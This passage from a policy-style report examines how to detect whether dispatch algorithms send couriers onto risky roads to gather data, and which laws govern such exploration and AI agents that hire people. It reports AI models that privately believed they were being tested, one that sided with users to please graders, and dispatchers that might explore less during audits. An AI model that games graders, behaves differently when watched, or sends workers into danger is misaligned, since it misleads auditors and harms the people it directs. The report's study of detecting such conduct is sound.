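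Researchers can also look at the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it works. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe a target model's activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from that description. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must have captured something about the activations. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, this method helped reveal cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it.

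Anthropic already uses tools of this kind in some of its monitors, but according to Lindsey they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) similarly warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood.

Even a perfect reading of an AI system's activations might not reveal a motive. In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast to Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) studied models playing a game of combining elements to discover new ones. In Llama 3.1 70B, they found an internal feature that closely tracked how little the model had used each element, with a correlation of 0.73. But an AI dispatcher needs to track how little it knows about a road both to explore the road and to avoid it. When the researchers switched the feature off, most of the model's moves became invalid, so the experiment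 couldn't isolate the feature's effect on exploration.

An auditor can still use internal readings to decide which assignments to replay. The readings can also show whether an agent suspects it is being tested. If it does, that would cast doubt on a reassuring result from any of the other methods.

### False alarms and missed motives

Each test can give a false positive or a false negative. The table shows the results to expect for common kinds of dispatcher. The last column assumes a replay that removes learning but keeps the records needed for traffic and rotas.

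| Reason for the assignment | Favours places with little data | Depends on how many trips remain | Identical requests get different answers | Changes in a replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper confidence bound | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Thompson sampling | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Epsilon-greedy choice | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Planning that values information | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Spreading traffic | Often | No | Yes | No |
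| Rota for fairness | Sometimes | No | Yes | No |
| Random choice between equal routes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Best-looking route, with data as a by-product | No | No | No | No |
| Experiment planned by people | Depends on the plan | Depends on the plan | Depends on the plan | No |

Of the three outside tests, only the one based on the number of remaining trips can show by itself whether data collection is a motive or a by-product, and it works only on systems that plan ahead. The other two tests need follow-up questions.

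An app that spreads traffic to avoid congestion can look just like one that uses Thompson sampling, because both send some drivers down quiet roads and give different answers to identical requests. The spreading should mostly stop at three in the morning, when there is no traffic to spread. If the app still sends one driver in fifty down the side road at that hour, congestion is a poor explanation. The test requests can also trigger spreading, since an app that receives 150 requests from the same car park may route them as if 150 cars were about to leave.

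If a company assigns an unpopular district by rota, a courier who went there yesterday should be less likely to go today, however much data the company has. If the company is exploring the district to gather data, all couriers should be sent there less often once enough trips have been recorded, regardless of who made them.

Random choice between equal routes gives the same results as epsilon-greedy choice in all three outside tests, but the app's own time estimates can help tell them apart. If the app shows 30 minutes for both routes, choosing at random adds nothing to the driver's estimated time. If it recommends a 32-minute route over a 30-minute one, it isn't breaking a tie. An engineer could also write a program that always breaks ties in favour of the road with less data. That program would have a data-collection motive even though its drivers expected to lose no time, and they could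 still face an extra risk of injury.

Rare exploration is easy to miss. If a dispatcher explores on one trip in a thousand, there is a 55 percent chance that 590 requests include no exploratory trip. At that rate, a large company could still run thousands of exploratory trips a day.

A system might also behave differently during a test. When Højmark and colleagues stated the preferences in the model's instructions, one model decided to side with users because it expected graders to reward that. A company could similarly exclude known auditors' accounts from its experiments, whether or not it meant to hide anything. The Instacart volunteers avoided part of this problem by using ordinary customer accounts. Auditors can also compare the rate of unusual assignments during the audit with the rate in couriers' pooled records from before it began. If the dispatcher explores on 5 percent of ordinary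 trips but on none during the audit, the audit has missed that exploration.

Testing the software can't reveal a motive that only the people running it have. A replay would have cleared every trip in Google's routing experiment, for example, because only the researchers wanted the data. An auditor has to ask whether the company would have made the plan if it couldn't keep the results, and look for the answer in experiment plans, internal messages and sales material.

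## What the law requires platforms to disclose and prevent

An auditor can read a company's experiment plans only if the company shares them or the law requires it to. The law also limits how much danger a company may send someone into. Suppose a delivery platform sends a courier down the unmarked new road from the two-road example, partly to record how long the trip takes. No law in the EU, the United States or China seems to forbid the trip merely because the company wants the data. Safety law may forbid it because of the danger, disclosure rules may require the company to say why it sent her, and research rules may require the courier's consent if the trip counts as research. Her protection depends mostly on where she works and whether the law treats her as an employee.

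### The Platform Work Directive

The most detailed rules are in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive. It covers platforms that organise paid work in the EU, wherever the company is based. Its rules on algorithms protect everyone who does the work, including the self-employed.

Article 9 requires platforms to tell workers the main parameters their automated systems take into account and how much each one matters. They must do so by the first working day, before any change that affects working conditions, and whenever a worker asks. An exploration bonus could easily be a main parameter. In the earlier example of a busy and a quiet district, the bonus made up 1.36 of the quiet district's score of 1.86, or 73 percent. But if a dispatcher picks a road at random on one trip in fifty, the company could argue that chance is only a minor parameter.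 And if a trained agent has learned on its own to seek information, its engineers may not know they have a parameter to disclose.

Article 11 gives workers a right to an explanation of any decision that an automated system takes or supports, and the directive's definition of such systems includes those that organise assignments. A courier could therefore ask why she got a particular order, and an honest answer would have to mention data gathering if that determined the assignment. She can also ask for a review, which the company must answer in writing within two weeks. Both rights depend on her asking, and she has no reason to ask if an order meant to gather data looks like any other. A human must make any decision to suspend or dismiss her, but software can still choose her route without human involvement.

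At least every two years, platforms must also evaluate how automated decisions affect workers. A courier who makes 20 trips a day, 250 days a year, completes 10,000 trips in two years. If the dispatcher explores on one trip in fifty, 200 of those trips are exploratory.

Article 12 comes closest to prohibiting a dangerous exploratory trip. It requires platforms to assess the risks their automated systems pose to workers, including accidents, and to take preventive measures. It also bars platforms from using the systems in ways that put workers' safety at risk. Taken literally, that would rule out ordinary deliveries too, since every road carries some risk. Courts will therefore probably ask whether the company could have avoided the added danger. A company would struggle to defend an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of serious injury on a road that is slower on average. Its motive wouldn't matter, nor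 would it help to call the trip routine.

However, Article 12 protects only people in an employment relationship. A self-employed courier can find out why the platform chose a dangerous road, but the directive doesn't require the platform to give her a safer one. Her best way to get that protection may be to show that she is really an employee. If the facts show direction and control, the law presumes employment and the platform has to prove otherwise. Those facts include how the platform uses automated systems to organise the work, so showing that software dictates her route could help her case.

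A courier generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until her country has written it into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), a Hungarian report based on EUobserver's count. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had implemented parts of the directive. The day before the deadline, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) counted three countries, leaving out Lithuania, and reported that eight others, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. Unions warn that some governments plan to weaken existing labour laws, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026). The European Commission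 urged governments to adopt the rules "swiftly, fully and effectively", *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported.

### Data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies in every EU country. A courier's location record is personal data, so the company must tell her why it collects the record and may not later use it for an incompatible purpose. European regulators have advised since 2013 that a phrase such as "improving users' experience" is usually too vague to count as a purpose.

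This rule, called *purpose limitation*, controls what the company does with her data, but not where it sends her. A platform could disclose that it uses trips to estimate travel times on little-used roads, and she still wouldn't know which trips served that purpose or how dangerous they were. Once the company has averaged many trips into one travel time for a road, the result may not be personal data.

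In 2021 Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho, the Italian arm of the delivery company Glovo, €2.6 million. Foodinho had not properly explained to riders how its system worked, and it lacked adequate safeguards to ensure that the system's results were accurate and fair. The authority fined it another €5 million in 2024, partly for sharing riders' locations with other companies without telling the riders, including when they weren't working. The 2021 decision is more useful here because it treated the way an algorithm distributes work as a matter of data protection.

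The other cases began when drivers asked the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola for the data held about them. A Dutch court decided in 2021 that Uber's system for matching drivers with passengers did not affect drivers enough to give them a right to an explanation. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed and ordered both companies to explain how automated systems used drivers' data to allocate work. It rejected trade secrecy as a reason to withhold everything.

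The EU's highest court went further in February 2025, in a case about a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It ruled that a company has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, and suggested describing how different personal data would have changed the result. A courier might then learn that the platform would have sent someone else if she had been two streets further away. Revealing a data-collection motive takes a similar comparison, but the company would have to work out what it would have done if it couldn't keep the data from the trip.

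The GDPR therefore covers exploration even when nobody calls it an experiment, but mainly by giving couriers the right to ask about it. Companies have sometimes obstructed such requests. Privacy International and its co-signatories cited a €10 million Dutch fine against Uber for doing so. Penalties can be much larger when drivers lose their livelihoods. Simet and Bacciarelli report that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for firing drivers through automated systems.

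### The AI Act's rules on work and testing

The European Union's AI Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including allocating tasks based on people's behaviour or personal traits. A dispatch system that gives the worst roads to couriers who rarely refuse an order would fit that description. A system that assigns roads based only on how few records they have and which courier is nearest might not, although the same category also covers decisions about the terms of work. A system could therefore avoid the stricter rules because it doesn't use couriers' behaviour or traits, even if it sends them onto dangerous roads.

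The developer of a high-risk system must identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health and safety, and an employer must tell workers before using it. These duties would apply to exploration whatever the company called it. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed them, and for work allocation they now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.

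The Omnibus also changed the definition of a *safety component*, which determines whether AI used to manage road traffic is high-risk. Software that serves only efficiency or convenience doesn't qualify unless its failure or malfunction would endanger people. A routing program that sends a driver somewhere dangerous to collect data about the road is working as its designers intended, so a company could argue that it hasn't malfunctioned.

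Articles 60 and 61 of the AI Act cover tests of high-risk systems on real people. The company needs an approved plan and can normally run the test for at most six months. Participants must give informed consent after hearing what the test is for, how long it lasts and what inconvenience it may cause, and they can withdraw at any time. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, such as a choice of route, but this can't undo an injury.

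Most exploration would fall outside these articles because they cover tests carried out before a system goes on the market or into service, and a dispatcher already in service can keep exploring for years. The articles also deal with tests of the AI, while an exploratory trip tests the road. DoorDash's random batching decisions look more like the tests the articles describe, because the company used them to train a program before putting it into service. If DoorDash had made them in Europe after these rules began to apply, the main question would have been whether the program was high-risk.

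Drivers who use navigation apps are customers and have none of the platform workers' rights, but a separate ban in the Act might protect them. The ban has applied since February 2025 and covers purposely deceptive techniques that lead people into decisions they would not otherwise make, if significant harm is reasonably likely. If each trip carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of serious injury, an injury is unlikely on any one trip but almost certain to happen to someone over 100,000 trips. It is unclear whether a court would consider the risk to one driver or the risk across all trips, or whether it would call an unexplained route deceptive.

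### The United States

The US federal rules on human subjects cover research that federal agencies conduct or fund, with separate rules for trials of products such as drugs. They define research as a systematic investigation meant to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A company that spends its own money to find out whether a road suits its own vans is outside the rules because of both its funding and its purpose, even if it openly calls the trips an experiment.

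Some states go further. Since 2002, Maryland has required all research on people in the state to follow the federal rules, whoever pays for it, and Virginia has a similar law. In 2014 the law professors James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry argued that Facebook had broken Maryland's law by altering users' news feeds to study their emotions. But both states count a study as research only if it is meant to produce generalisable knowledge, so a company that wants to know only about one road could say it isn't doing research.

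Federal workplace safety law requires employers to keep work free of *recognised* hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. This duty covers only employees, and most app couriers and drivers work as independent contractors. Even for employees, the duty is hard to apply to exploration because nobody may have recognised the hazards on a new road before the first trip. A company would have a weaker excuse if it knew that drivers avoided the road after dark.

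State and city rules fill some of the gap for contractors. New York City lets restaurant couriers set a maximum distance and refuse trips over bridges or through tunnels, and it requires apps to show them the distance and pick-up address before they accept. Couriers can therefore avoid some risky trips without knowing why the app offered them. California requires app companies to insure drivers against injuries on the job, and Washington State extends workers' compensation to ride-hailing drivers, but both mainly help after someone gets hurt. From January 2027, California's privacy regulations will also require businesses that automate important decisions about employment or contract work to state their specific purpose for doing so beforehand. That could require them to disclose a data-collection motive, if regulators treat collecting data as part of the purpose rather than a side benefit.

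Elsewhere in the country, a platform can often send a contractor on a riskier trip for data without telling her. She may be able to sue for negligence if she is injured, but she would have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care.

### China and the new international treaty

Since March 2022, China's main rule on dispatch algorithms has required platforms that schedule people's work to protect workers' rights when designing the algorithms for order allocation, pay, working hours and penalties. Platforms must also publish the basic principles and purposes of their recommendation algorithms, and the government keeps a public register that includes some dispatch algorithms. In late 2024, regulators began a campaign against algorithms that cut delivery times so far that accidents rose.

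These rules apply whether or not a company calls something an experiment, but they mainly address pressure from short delivery times. They don't specifically require a company to tell a courier that it chose her road to collect data. India has also acted on time pressure by restricting promises of ten-minute delivery (Simet and Bacciarelli, *AI Runs the Global Gig Economy. Governments Must Respond*, 2026).

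The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour, adopted Convention No. 193, a treaty on platform work, on 12 June 2026. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) calls it the first global treaty with binding standards for such work. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions (De Stefano, *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, 2026). Like other ILO conventions, it binds only the countries that ratify it. According to Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No 193*, those countries don't have to treat platform workers as employees, but they must ensure that a worker's status depends on the facts of the work and not on the contract alone.

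The convention's duty to prevent accidents covers self-employed workers, unlike the safety rules in the EU directive and US federal law. Governments may adapt the protection to a worker's status, but De Stefano argues they can't exclude the self-employed altogether. De Stefano assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, so employers may well read the text more narrowly.

Article 5 lets a worker leave a situation she reasonably believes is an imminent and serious danger, without suffering undue consequences. That would cover a storm but probably not an extra 1 in 10,000 risk, and she can't act on a danger the platform hasn't told her about. The protection against consequences could still matter a great deal, because drivers in a dozen countries told Human Rights Watch that they accepted unsafe rides to protect their ratings. In 2020 a court in Bologna found that Deliveroo's system unlawfully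 cut riders' access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike.

The convention's disclosure rules are weaker than the EU's. Platforms have to tell workers that they use automated systems and how far those systems affect working conditions, but they don't have to list the main parameters. A worker can ask for a written explanation only of a significant decision that harms her working arrangements or access to work, so a single dangerous order might not qualify.

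Article 16 may be more useful. It forbids using workers' data in ways that conflict with their rights under the convention, including the right to a safe and healthy working environment. De Stefano's example is a platform that uses data to identify union organisers. The same reasoning could apply to a platform that uses riders' speeds to keep shortening their time limits. It applies less clearly to exploration, because workers face the danger before the data is collected.

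Governments will have a lot of room to interpret the rules on algorithms. Employers' and workers' representatives negotiated several of them behind closed doors, leaving few records of what the negotiators intended. In *ILO Adopts Convention Governing Platform Workers*, the law firm Littler also reports an objection that such provisions go beyond labour standards into technology, and says it is too early to know how countries will apply them.

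The table compares the main rules for a courier on an exploratory trip that nobody has called an experiment.

| Rule | What the company has to disclose | Limit on danger | Does it apply to the trip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive | Main parameters, and reasons on request | Yes, for employees | Yes, where national law includes it |
| GDPR | Purpose of using her data, and the logic of some decisions | None directly | Partly |
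| AI Act, high-risk duties | Use of the system | Yes | From December 2027, if the system is high-risk |
| AI Act, testing rules | Aim of the test | Yes | Usually not |
| US human-subjects rules | Purpose and risks of the research | Yes | Usually not |
| US workplace safety law | Not the reason for an assignment | Recognised hazards, for employees | Only if she is an employee |
| China's 2022 rules | Basic principles and purposes | General duty to protect workers | Yes, but not specifically |
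| ILO Convention No. 193 | Use and effects of automated systems | Yes, adapted to her status | Where a country has ratified it |

### When an AI agent does the hiring

Most of these rules assume that the company running the platform also runs the software that assigns the work. On a marketplace such as RentAHuman, a customer may run that software instead. Suppose someone asks an AI agent to find out whether a bridge is open, and the agent hires a woman to photograph it. She slips on the flooded bank and breaks her back. She can't sue the agent, because it isn't a legal person, so she would have to bring a claim against its user, the marketplace or the developer.

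The user is the most obvious party to hold liable. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website chatbot was responsible for its own false statements, and held the airline liable. By similar reasoning, a user who lets an agent hire people would probably owe them their pay. Compensation for an injury is less certain. An injured worker would usually have to show that the user was careless, and the user could reply, for example, that they had only asked for information about a bridge. Carelessness would be easier to prove if the user had set no limit on where the agent could send people.

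Krook discusses much the same situation in criminal law, where a user gives an agent a lawful goal and the agent commits a crime while pursuing it. The hired worker may know too little to be guilty, the user may not have intended the crime, and the developer may not have been able to predict it. Krook calls the result a *responsibility gap*, a term the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004. Krook proposes holding users and workers strictly liable, meaning without proof of intent, for risks that are common knowledge. Such a rule might cover a user whose agent sent someone onto a glacier, but an unmarked hazard on a new road is not common knowledge. The proposal would also need adjusting for cases where the worker is the person hurt.

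The marketplace's position is less settled. The Platform Work Directive applies to a service that organises paid work by individuals and uses automated monitoring or decision-making. RentAHuman does more than carry advertisements, because it holds the payment and lets agents search for workers, but the customer's agent chooses the worker and writes the task. If a court decided that the marketplace was a platform, it would still have to decide whether the marketplace must explain decisions made by software it doesn't control. The ILO convention raises a similar question about which sites it covers. De Stefano reads it as excluding sites that only carry advertisements and including those that structure how workers are matched or paid.

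EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a stricter directive on product liability, which covers software placed on the market after that date. An injured person won't have to prove that the developer was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the injury. When courts judge whether a product was defective, they must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after release. A developer could therefore be liable for an agent that learned to send people into danger for information, even if nobody programmed it to. The injured person would still have to persuade a court that people were entitled to expect a safer product. The directive also exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

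A developer who adds an exploration bonus can hardly claim that the resulting trips were unpredictable. It is harder to foresee that an agent will learn to seek information without such a bonus, but causal diagrams like those of Everitt and colleagues can show before training that the agent may gain from doing so. If checking for such incentives becomes normal practice, courts may start to treat a failure to check as negligence.

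The injured woman also has to find out who the user is before she can claim against them. Krook includes a case with an anonymous user, and Mehta and Deshkumar found that RentAHuman labelled nearly all its posters as human, including those that used software. If the marketplace doesn't verify its customers, a right to compensation from the user may be worth very little to her.
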